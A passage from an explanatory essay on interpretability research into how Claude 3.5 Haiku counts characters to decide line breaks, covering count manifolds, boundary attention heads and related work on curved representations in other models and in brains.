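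The researchers began by probing and editing activations but made little progress, partly because their probes targeted mixtures of quantities that the model represents separately. They learned what to look for by examining sparse features. Using a crosscoder with a dictionary of ten million features, they found two that were active on the word "called". One usually responds at counts of about 35 to 55 and the other at about 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, since the second feature is active on "called" even though the count there is 42. To find more such features, they averaged the activity of every feature at each count. Ten features had averages that rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. At most counts, two of the ten were active.

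The features respond to wider ranges at higher counts, so they divide the beginning of a line more finely than the end. The task doesn't seem to require this, since a word that is one character too long doesn't fit whether the line has 20 characters or 150. But errors in the estimated lengths of tokens could add up along the line, making the count less certain towards the end.

Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges with dictionaries of different sizes, which is evidence that the crosscoder's division of the smooth curve into ten features isn't arbitrary. They suggest that the start of the line gives the features a natural anchor. The match isn't complete, however, and some features combine the count with other information. They also found three features that respond at the same counts, roughly 20 to 45, but one responds at all line widths, one responds more on wide lines, and one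 responds more on lines that are close to their limit.

The researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count. Six principal components capture 95% of the variation among the resulting 150 vectors. In these six dimensions, the averages follow a twisting curve, the count manifold, which looks like a helix in the first three dimensions and has a more complicated twist in the other three. Averaging cancels out most information unrelated to the count, so the 95% doesn't measure how much of a single activation the count takes up.

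The ten features and the curve describe the same structure. When the researchers rebuilt every activation from the ten features alone and averaged again, the new curve stayed close to the original, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Between the kinks, the relative strengths of the two or three active features determine the location on the curve.

A third description uses 150 logistic probes, one for each count from 1 to 150, which together assign a probability to each count. After layer 1, their root-mean-square error is 5 characters. Six dimensions capture 82% of the variation among the probes' weights. Each probe responds most strongly near its own count but also weakly at some distant counts. This pattern, called *ringing*, results from fitting a sharply bent curve into few dimensions.

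The size of an activation distinguishes one position from another in a magnitude code, but it has a different role here. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate of the count, and that the length of the activation's projection into the six dimensions gives the model's confidence in that estimate. They did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its counting, so the claim about confidence is untested.

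Outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on this model because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the same curve in open models.

### Editing the count

Two interventions tested whether the model uses this subspace. The first set the activation's components along the main count directions to zero in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. Removing a random subspace of the same size served as a control.

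The researchers acknowledge that removing the subspace could damage more than the character count, because with superposition, a subspace that PCA finds for one quantity can also contain parts of many others. They consider this less likely here because the model needs the character count at nearly every token, which leaves little opportunity for other quantities to share the subspace. The small effect on tokens other than newlines supports this view.

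The second intervention replaced one count with another. Let μ₄₂ be the average activation at a count of 42, and μ_c the average at some other count c. At the word "called", the researchers changed the activation a to

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers for a range of counts c. They also edited the preceding token, "also", setting its count six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. The edit changed whether the model broke the line, even when restricted to the six dimensions of the curve.

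So the six dimensions contain enough information about the count to control the output. The experiment is less informative about how much the bends matter, because such an edit would work for any code within those dimensions, including a straight one. Comparing it with an edit along the linear probe's single axis would address that.

### Adding up token lengths

The model first needs the length of each token, which the token's embedding encodes. Gurnee and colleagues compared the embeddings of tokens with 1 to 14 characters and found that the lengths lie roughly on a circle, with an oscillation in a third dimension. They also found features for short, medium and long words in layer 0.

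Adding these lengths is harder for a transformer than for a recurrent network, which can keep a running total. An attention head outputs a weighted average, and the average length of the tokens on a line doesn't grow as the line gets longer. The solution is to include the last newline in the average as an anchor.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a toy head. Each token since the newline gets a fixed share α of the attention, and the newline gets whatever is left. The newline contributes nothing to the output, while each token contributes a fixed vector v multiplied by its length. After tokens of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓⱼ, the head outputs

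α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ)v

With α = 0.05, a line of 42 characters gives 2.1v. The newline acts much like the start marker that lets a model recover a token's index, except that the count restarts on every line. The toy head stops working after 1/α tokens, here 20, because by then the attention weight on the newline has fallen to zero.

The real heads work more crudely, and each covers only part of the line. For the first few tokens a head attends only to the newline. It then gradually spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. If the newline still gets all the attention, the line must be short. If it gets none, the line must have at least a certain number of tokens, and the head multiplies that number by a typical token length of four or five characters. Finally, it corrects for the lengths of the tokens it attends to. The next table shows how this works in head 1 of layer 0:

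| Attention of the head | What this implies about the line | Counts that the output favours |
|---|---|---|
| All on the newline | At most about three tokens, or 15 characters | 5–20, and against 30–80 |
| None on the newline | About eight tokens of five characters | About 40 |
| None on the newline, recent tokens under four characters | Shorter than usual for eight tokens | 10–35, and against those above 40 |
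| None on the newline, recent tokens of five or more characters | Longer than usual for eight tokens | Above 40, and against 10–35 |

When the head divides its attention between the newline and other tokens, its output lies between these cases. In the aluminum example, the unfinished line has eight tokens if the number, the comma and each word count as one token each. The head's default of 40 is already close to the true count of 42.

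Other heads begin to spread their attention at different distances from the newline. On average, each layer 0 head writes along an almost straight line in the count subspace, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added. For example, if one head's output grows along a first direction until the count reaches 20 and then stays constant, while another's grows along a second direction from 20 to 40, their sum moves along the first direction and then along the second. With more heads and more gradual transitions, the path bends smoothly.

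The researchers compared the summed outputs with the 150 probe vectors and took the best-matching count as the estimate. This estimate has an R² of 0.93 for five important heads in layer 0 and 0.97 for eleven heads from the first two layers. Layer 1 heads use token lengths, as layer 0 heads do, but can combine them with the first estimate from layer 0. Their input is already curved, so each can output a curve by itself. Responses to particular counts become narrower over the first few layers, so the model keeps refining the count after its first estimate.

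This account leaves out the MLP layers, which process each token's activation separately. Gurnee and colleagues omit them because attention affects the count about four times as much. The simplification is reasonable, but it leaves the account incomplete even for the first two layers.

### Estimating the limit from earlier lines

The model also has to estimate the line-width limit, and it stores the information for this at the newlines. A separate set of features on newline tokens responds to the number of characters since the previous newline. Like the count features, these cover the possible widths in overlapping ranges. The algorithm appears to be similar to the one for counting characters, but some of the attention heads are different. The researchers attribute this difference to the current token being a newline itself, which means the head has to attend to the newline before it.

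It is unclear how the model combines the lengths of several lines into one limit. It might use the length of the longest line in the document, or an average that gives recent lines more weight. In the aluminum example, the longest line suggests a limit of at least 49 characters, while the most recent line has only 47. A model that used only averages would tend to underestimate the limit, because most lines end a few characters short of it.

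Some features respond to how many characters were left unused when a line ended, which helps the model predict the first word of the next line. If a line stopped well before the limit, the next word must have been too long for the remaining space, which rules out short words.

### Heads that detect the end of the line

The model determines how close the line is to its limit by comparing the character count at the current token with the line width at an earlier newline. An attention head can do this by matching the current token's query with the newline's key. Gurnee and colleagues call such heads *boundary heads*. They found them partly by tracing which pairs of features produced high attention scores, using a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). In the aluminum example, the strongest pair matched a feature for a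 current count of 35 to 50 characters with a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

The character count and the line width lie on separate curves that are only loosely aligned in the residual stream. The cosine similarity between their probe vectors, which would be 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones, reaches only about 0.25, and it is highest when the count and the width are equal. After the boundary head applies its query and key weights, the highest similarity is close to 1, and each count is most similar to a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

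A simplified version shows why this comparison works for lines of any width. Put count i on a circle at the angle iθ and width k on another circle at the angle kθ. If the head's weights line up the two circles and turn the count by a further εθ, the score is

cos((i + ε − k)θ)

The head attends most strongly to the newline when k − i = ε, meaning that exactly ε characters remain before the line reaches its limit, whether that limit is 50 or 120 characters. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the same mechanism works for other separators, such as double newlines or the vertical bars in tables.

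One head is not enough to determine how many characters remain. Its response rises to a peak and then falls, so the same value can occur on both sides of the peak. One of the boundary heads gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads with different offsets, usually in groups of about three, and this is where their outputs change most in one such group:

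| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output again lies almost on a line, while the sum of the outputs traces a curve that spaces all the values evenly. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variation in this curve, whereas the character count needs six to reach 95%. Fewer dimensions may be enough here because the relevant range is much smaller. The researchers say that after finding the first boundary head, they correctly predicted that others must exist to supply the curvature. This prediction is a useful test of the geometric account because a list of features alone would not have led to it so directly.

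They repeated the two interventions on this smaller subspace. As before, removing it had a large effect only before newlines. In the aluminum example, replacing the average for one number of remaining characters with the average for another changed the probability of a newline.

### Does the next word fit?

The features that respond to an approaching limit appear about a third of the way through the model and don't depend on the next word, but later features do. In the aluminum example, the feature with the most influence on the output responds when the next word would exceed the limit. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit. Other features lower the probability of a newline when the next word just fits.

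At about 90% of the model's depth, the researchers averaged activations for each number of remaining characters i and each next-token length j, both from 1 to 15. The averages for each count form a moderately bent curve, and the two curves lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. If the curves were straight, i and j could be plotted on perpendicular axes, and the diagonal i = j would separate the pairs in which the token fits from those in which it doesn't.

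Keeping the two counts on separate axes avoids a problem like the one in binding. If both counts increased along the same direction, their sum would be the same for a 10-character word with 8 characters remaining as for an 8-character word with 10 remaining, although only the 8-character word fits. With separate axes, a weighted sum can subtract the word's length from the characters remaining, and a single threshold then determines whether the word fits.

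On real text, a plane fitted to the averages separated tokens before a newline from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91. Given one random token of each kind, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from the model predicting a different word from the one that followed.

The model doesn't seem to use the more thorough strategy of considering every possible next word and transferring the probability of each one that won't fit to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and the probabilities differed more than simple transfers would explain. Their account therefore covers cases where one next word is clearly the most likely. They did not determine how the model handles several likely words of different lengths, or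 words made of several tokens.

### A line of 42 characters with a limit of 50

The two versions of the example differ only in the last step:

| Quantity | "aluminum" | "tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters on the current line | 42 | 42 |
| Limit | 50 | 50 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Next word, with its space and full stop | 10 | 5 |
| Correct output | newline | "tin" |

In the "aluminum" example, the heads in the first two layers place the activation at "called" near the point for 42 on the count curve. The boundary heads compare this count with the widths stored at earlier newlines, and their combined output indicates that about 8 characters remain. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the expected word. Since that length, 10, is more than 8, the activation falls on the side of the plane where the line should break.

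The margin is only two characters, or one if the full stop after "aluminum" is not counted. A typical error of 5 characters, as in the probes after layer 1, would often lead to the wrong decision. The model may do better because the estimate becomes more precise in later layers and the error at a count of 42 could be smaller than the average over all counts.

"aluminum." doesn't fit if the line limit is 49, 50 or 51 characters, but it fits exactly if the limit is 52, which the two earlier lines don't rule out. The model gives the newline a probability of 0.79, and even a model that counts perfectly should give it less than 1.

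### Inserting "@@"

If the model counts from an anchor, false anchors should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for text in which the counting heads attend to something other than a newline and found the string "@@". In the output of Git, a tool that records changes to code, this string marks the location of a change. Code can follow the marker on the same line, so it makes sense to start counting there rather than at the beginning of the line.

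The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage, where it has no such function, without changing the line length. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably.

Any strange insertion might confuse a language model, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings at the same places. Most moderately lowered the probability of a newline, but it remained the most likely token. A few, including ">>", "}}", "||" and "@@", had a much larger effect, and most of these are common in code or serve as separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the earlier newlines also tended to lower the probability of a new one more.

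The effect also occurred when the researchers asked the model which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" in a line could make the model underestimate its length. The error disappeared when the text after "@@" was by itself longer than the other line, as expected if the model counts from the marker. This result is more specific than the loss of a line break because it shows the direction of the error.

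The test supports the account of newlines as anchors, since the researchers used that account to predict an error on text that would be rare in training. It is weaker evidence about the later steps. The current count and the line width both depend on newlines, so a lower probability of a line break doesn't show which of the two changed. The code symbols may also lower this probability by making the model process the text as code, where line breaks follow other rules. The relation with attention makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but it is only a correlation. To test whether the change in attention causes the error, one could restore the heads' original attention after inserting the symbols and check whether the model predicts the line break again.

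### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features with *place cells*. *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space* describes these as neurons in the hippocampus that become much more active whenever an animal crosses one particular region of its surroundings, called the cell's *place field*. A population of such cells can represent where the animal is. A line of text corresponds to a one-dimensional track, and each count feature responds to a stretch of it.

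The features for an approaching limit also have a counterpart in the brain. *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes boundary vector cells, each of which responds to a boundary at a specific distance. Researchers proposed that input from these cells could explain where place cells are active, so distance from a boundary would help determine position. The language model instead computes the position on the line first, then compares it with the line width to get the distance from the end.

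The widening ranges also have a parallel in place cells. *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population correspond to rate of perceptual change* reports that place fields were smaller near any wall and larger further away, whereas the count features widen steadily from the start of the line to its end. This difference may come partly from averaging over many line widths, since the line ends at a different count for each width. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the widening to human and animal perception of number, which fits better because it becomes less precise as numbers grow.

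Place cells are individual neurons that researchers record directly, whereas the count features are directions that a crosscoder found under a requirement that only a few be active at once. This requirement favours cutting a curve into local ranges, so part of the resemblance may come from the method. The agreement between dictionaries of different sizes doesn't rule this out, because they were all trained to give sparse descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues call the parallels suggestive and the analogies imperfect.

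## Why would a count lie on a curve rather than a straight line?

A character count varies along one dimension, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku the average activations for different counts lie on a curve that spans six. Some explanations start from the network's need to keep 150 values distinct in few dimensions and compare them with other quantities. Others derive the curve from how often words occur together in the training text.

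### Room for 150 counts

If neighbouring counts are δ apart on a straight line, the vectors for 1 and 150 are 149δ apart. The network must then use either vectors of very different lengths or a small δ. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve avoids this choice because its vectors can all have about the same length.

Normalisation is a further problem for a straight line. A transformer rescales the activation to a standard length before each attention or MLP layer, so mainly its direction matters. All points on a ray from the origin would become the same point. If the line misses the origin because the activation also contains other information, it becomes an arc, and the angle between any two of its points stays below 180 degrees however long the line is.

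Even this angle is hard to use fully, because evenly spaced points on a line crowd together towards the ends of the arc. The best arrangement of 150 evenly spaced counts covers only 90 degrees. With all vectors at length 1, the closest neighbours are this far apart:

| Code after normalisation | Gap between closest neighbours |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced counts on a line | 0.0067 |
| Half a circle, divided evenly | 0.021 |
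| Full circle | 0.042 |
| Curve with three wavelengths in six dimensions | 0.090 |

The resolution argument explains why a network would use a curve instead of a straight line, but not which curve it would use. Any curve that winds enough without coming close to itself has room to keep the counts distinguishable.

### Moving along the curve

The second argument is that a straight line limits what the network can compute. On a single axis, a linear map can only scale the coordinate and, with a bias, shift it. If an attention head compares a character count i with a line width k by multiplying them, its score is proportional to ik. A count of 42 then scores higher with a width of 120 than with a width of 50, even though the line is close to its limit only in the second case.

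This argument needs a qualification, because a head can also use constants. A query (i, 1) and a key (1, −k) give the score i − k, which rises as the line fills up. That would do as a rough warning, but it can't peak when exactly ε characters remain. For a peak, it is enough to bend the code for the width once, into a parabola. The query (2(i + ε), 1) and the key (k, −k²) give

2(i + ε)k − k² = (i + ε)² − (k − i − ε)²

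The first term is the same for every key, so it doesn't affect the softmax, and the second is largest at k = i + ε. However, the parabola's values grow large, with k² reaching 22,500 at a width of 150. Sine and cosine pairs also allow such comparisons while keeping every vector the same length.

Take three pairs with periods of 150, 75 and 50. With θ = 2.4 degrees, which is one 150th of a full turn, the vector for count c is

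v(c) = (cos θc, sin θc, cos 2θc, sin 2θc, cos 3θc, sin 3θc)

Let M be the matrix that rotates the first pair by 2.4 degrees, the second by 4.8 and the third by 7.2. Then Mv(c) = v(c + 1) for every c. Applying M eight times turns v(42) into v(50) and v(112) into v(120), so a head with M⁸ built into its weights can detect when the count is eight characters short of the limit, at any line width.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that most strongly bent curves have no such matrix. No single linear map moves all the points of an irregularly bent curve along it by the same amount. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do slide the count curve along itself, so the computation argument constrains the curve's shape more than the resolution argument does.

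### Why the similarities ring

In the example with three pairs, the inner product of two vectors depends only on the *lag*, the difference between their counts. Each pair contributes one cosine:

| Lag | Period 150 | Period 75 | Period 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 | −1 |
| 53 | −0.60 | −0.27 | 0.93 | about 0.06 |
| 75 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The total falls from 3 to zero at a lag of about 19, reaches its lowest value, −1.32, at 31, rises slightly above zero just past 50, and falls again. The probes for character count show the same ringing.

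The negative values and the rebound have different causes. Each of the six coordinates averages zero over the 150 counts, so the similarities between one count and all 150 must add up to zero. If nearby counts have positive similarity, others must have negative similarity. The rebound comes from the fastest pair of coordinates, whose contribution rises from −0.73 to 1 between lags of 31 and 50, while the combined contribution of the slower pairs falls only from −0.59 to −1.

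To explain why a network would end up with such a code, Gurnee and colleagues start from the similarities that would be ideal for telling counts apart. They arrange the counts in a circle, to avoid special treatment of the ends, and ask for vectors that are similar to their near neighbours and orthogonal to all others. With 150 dimensions this is easy. With only five, the best approximation in the least-squares sense keeps the five eigenvectors of the similarity matrix with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the factor.)

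Each row of the ideal matrix is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues are the row's Fourier coefficients, the amounts of each wavelength that add up to the row. A row with one narrow peak contains many wavelengths. Keeping only a few eigenvectors removes the short wavelengths, and the remaining long waves can't add up to a peak that drops to zero and stays there. Their sum overshoots zero and swings back, much as an audio signal does near a sudden jump when a filter removes its high frequencies.

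Fourier components describe the measured curve well. They explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain the most possible. Part of the shortfall is probably because the count features widen as the count increases, while a sine wave has the same wavelength at 20 characters as at 120.

The researchers also simulated the packing problem directly. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and let each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve whose inner products showed two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend and ring more. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball.

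Ringing is a general effect of packing many graded values into few dimensions. It appears in the simulation, which contains no text, attention heads or training on line breaks, so ringing alone is weak evidence of how a network came to have its code. The curve is "optimal" only in the sense that it best fits a target similarity that Gurnee and colleagues chose. A network that could tolerate more confusion between distant counts would have a different target.

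If the account is right and later layers need a more precise count, the target peak should get narrower and the rings should grow with it. In the probes trained after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the peaks do become narrower and the rings higher at each step.

### Distances along the curve

The accounts so far assume that neighbouring counts should have similar vectors. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, instead ask how similarity between vectors relates to distance between the values they represent. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of days between two dates. Their main assumption is that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors is a decreasing function g of d².

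From this they prove that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept. The proof uses the squared distance between two vectors of length 1, which is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, or 2 − 2g(d²) here. Since g(0) = 1, this is close to −2g′(0)d² for small d. A small step d in the concept is therefore a step of √(−2g′(0)) · d along the curve, and adding up small steps gives the result for long paths.

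Modell and colleagues tested this on colours, dates and years. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, estimated distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with distances on the calendar. Years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small were in almost perfect order, but their distances along the curve didn't match the number of years between them. They matched closely (0.99) when the researchers used the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The researchers chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence for their theory than a prediction would have been.

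Their theorem describes how values are spaced along a curve but not how the curve bends, because a straight string and a coiled one can have the same marks at the same intervals. They give a computational reason for the bends. A simple arc is enough if later layers only need to read the value z with a weighted sum. If they also need z², z³ and so on up to zᵖ, the curve has to extend through p + 2 dimensions.

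Count features widen towards the end of the line, which suggests that high counts lie closer together on the curve. If so, a boundary head whose rotation moves 42 to 50 would move 112 past 120. The boundary heads' offsets should then grow with the line width, unless their weights do something more complicated than a rotation. Measuring the offset separately for narrow and wide lines would test this.

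### Curves from the statistics of text

Waves can also come from the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They found that for month names, this frequency, after correcting for how common each word is, depends mainly on the time between the months. The corrected frequency is therefore about the same for January and March as for June and August. They call this property *translation symmetry*.

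A table of these values for the twelve months has rows that are shifted copies of each other, so its eigenvectors are again sines and cosines. An embedding model with limited dimensions learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance, as exp(−Δ/σ). If the whole year has length 2, the wave that completes n cycles per year then has the amplitude

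aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

For σ = 1, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. A plot of the first two principal components shows a circle, and later components add smaller ripples. The predicted shapes also match those found in larger text-embedding models and in the internal activations of language models.

Historical years, like character counts, don't wrap around. For such open ranges, the theory still predicts waves, but they don't fit a whole number of times into the range. The slowest can be close to half a wave that rises from one end to the other. Half a wave is nearly straight, and a linear fit between it and the underlying value has an R² of 0.986. On the closed curve with three wavelengths, even a linear probe on all six coordinates reaches only 0.83, because the curve has to return to its start. The linear score of 0.985 for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is consistent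 with an open curve.

The geometry is also surprisingly robust to missing data. The researchers took a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words from Wikipedia and deleted every entry that paired one month with another. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right order around a circle (the plot left out "May", which has other meanings). The order can be recovered from the months' co-occurrences with other words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough, while number words, which have no season, didn't help.

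### Do these accounts compete?

The optimality and statistical accounts use the same mathematics. Both start with a table of similarities that depend only on distance and keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Gurnee and colleagues chose their table as a plausible target for a network that counts, while Karkada and colleagues measured theirs in text. The statistical account could explain why a network has the target that the optimality account assumes.

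Applying this to character counts takes an extra step, because the proofs concern words and no word stands for "42 characters so far". The model has to compute the count from token lengths before it can place the count on a curve. One could treat the count as a hidden variable, like the season. Lines with 42 and 43 characters continue in almost the same way, while lines with 42 and 90 characters usually don't, so a model has reason to represent 42 and 43 similarly. However, this regularity depends on the whole line, and the theory covers only pairs of words.

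The sharpening across layers seems to favour the computational explanation, because the training text is the same for all layers. But Karkada and colleagues observed a similar change in the representations of months, which become more circular from layer to layer when the context makes clear that "May" is a month. Later layers might sharpen the count in the same way, by removing uncertainty.

The need for precision also comes from the text, because a model trained on text without fixed-width lines would gain nothing from counting characters. So I see little conflict between the accounts. Text determines which counts a model should treat alike and how finely it should separate them, and representing those similarities in a limited number of dimensions then produces a rippled curve.

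They could still differ on how easily a linear map moves points along the curve. In the example with three pairs, the matrix M is possible because each frequency has both a sine and a cosine. On an open range, the statistical theory predicts only one of the two at each frequency, so no matrix can move every point of a low-dimensional curve by exactly the same amount. If the count curve in a trained model allowed more accurate shifts than the statistics of its text predict, that would be evidence that the network shaped the curve for the boundary heads' comparison.

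### Numbers on a helix

The codes in the examples above rely mostly on long waves, and each shorter wave adds detail. Language models represent written numbers with a different set of wavelengths. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B solve problems of the form a + b with numbers from 0 to 99. A Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations for number tokens showed strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component rose almost linearly as the number increased from 0 to 99.

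The researchers combined these findings in a *generalised helix*, which has one straight axis and four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The short periods suit the decimal system. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even numbers. The period of 100 has less direct support. They were cautious about low frequencies in the Fourier analysis and chose 100 partly for its large amplitude and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

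Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. With a period of 10, the number 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 5 is half a turn. Together they make 1.2 turns, which ends at the same place as 0.2 turns, so the last digit of the sum is 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b and read the answer from that helix.

They tested the code by running GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, a′ + b, and replacing the activation for a′ with a reconstruction of the activation for a. The table shows how much each reconstruction raised the score of the answer to a + b, using the best layer. The same test on other tasks is alongside:

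| Task | Full activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix does better than PCA with nine components, although PCA captures the most variance. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix but does much worse. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no effect, so the result isn't due to the formula's flexibility. For division and multiplication, the helix does worse than PCA, which suggests that number tokens also have structure that the helix misses.

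Karkada and colleagues measured a smooth exponential fall-off in co-occurrence with distance for months and years, which would not produce strong peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Their more general theorem still allows such peaks, because it holds however co-occurrence depends on distance. If numbers that differ by a multiple of ten occur together more often than others, the theory predicts a strong wave with period 10.

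### Positions as remainders

Brains seem to use codes with several periods as well. *Grid cells* are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that are each active at many places, which form a triangular lattice. Neighbouring cells share a spacing, so together they indicate where the animal is within one period but not which period it is in. Measured spacings range from about 30 to 70 cm, while rats forage over 100 metres or more.

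Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, explained how such short periods can cover such long distances. Along one dimension, each group of cells gives the remainder of the position after division by its period. With periods of 3 and 4, the remainders are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
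| Remainder, period 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Remainder, period 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

No pair of remainders occurs twice before position 12. If no two periods share a common factor, the range is the product of the periods, so it grows very quickly. Periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 cover more than a million positions with only 80 possible remainders in total. Updating is also easy, because a step forward adds one to each remainder without using information from the others, whereas going from 99 to 100 in decimal notation requires a carry.

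This code is vulnerable to noise. Position 1 has the remainders 1 and 1. Misreading the second as 2 gives position 10, so the smallest possible error in one remainder moves the estimate most of the way across the range. Uncertainty also shortens the usable range. In an example from Fiete and colleagues, groups with periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm don't return exactly to their combined starting state for over 23 metres. But if each group is accurate only to 1 cm, the code becomes ambiguous after 108 cm, where all three are within 1 cm of their starting values.

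Spare capacity makes it possible to correct such errors. With periods of 15, 17, 19 and 22, any two remainders are enough to identify a position from 0 to 250. If one remainder is off by one, the four together give a position thousands of steps outside this range, which reveals the error. A decoder can then leave out one remainder at a time until the others agree on a position within the range. Fiete and colleagues estimate that twelve groups of grid cells with realistic noise could cover 2 km at a resolution of 6 cm. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) found that the resolution of nested periodic codes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each neuron is unreliable.

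For a count from 1 to 150, one can compare the two kinds of code directly. Both codes in the next table use three sine and cosine pairs with a total length of 1:

| | Periods 150, 75 and 50 | Periods 5, 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between 42 and 43 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| Smallest distance between any two counts | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Closest to 42 | 41 and 43 | 132 |

The smallest distance between two counts is more than five times larger with short periods than with long ones. But with short periods, noise above 0.25, half that smallest distance, can turn 42 into 132. With long periods, noise of the same size along the curve changes the count by about three. When breaking lines, frequent errors of a few characters do much less harm than an occasional error of 90, so training on this task should favor long periods. Addition requires the exact last digit, so an answer that is off by one is as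 wrong as one that is off by more.

Grid cells may not work by remainders alone. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* proposes that their periods form a geometric progression, each smaller than the last by a constant factor. The largest period then gives the animal's rough location, and each smaller one narrows it further, like successive digits of a number. This code is closer than a remainder code to the long and short waves of the count curve, because an error in the finest period moves the estimate only a little.

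## Does the same geometry appear in other models and other counting tasks?

Researchers have looked in open models for curves like the count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same line-breaking task and tasks that involve counting words, characters in a code string, or items in a list. They found similar curves in many of these cases. There is less evidence that the models depend on the shape of the curve and not just on the count it represents.

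### Line breaking in open models

T-Tech took 1,000 web documents without newlines, broke them into lines of at most 150 characters, and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last newline. At each place where a line should end, the researchers checked whether the model's most likely next token contained a newline.

Gemma-2 models passed this test 71% to 78% of the time, and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters passed it 61% to 68% of the time. The pass rate for Pythia models rose from 36% at 160 million parameters to 64% at 410 million. GPT-2-XL passed only 20% of the time, although it is nearly four times as large as Pythia-410m. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data, which is plausible because Pythia's includes fixed-width text such as source code, emails and court opinions.

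The researchers then trained a linear probe for the count at every layer of seven models. At the best layer, they averaged the activations for each count and applied PCA to the averages:

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
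| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In the models with high probe scores, the averages follow a smooth curve in the order of the counts. T-Tech measured how fast the curve turns in the plane of the first two principal components. In Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, a full turn takes about 155 characters. (The study labels these periods in tokens, but its positions are characters.) So the curve makes slightly less than one turn over a line of 150 characters. A period this close to the length of the range could be an artefact of PCA.

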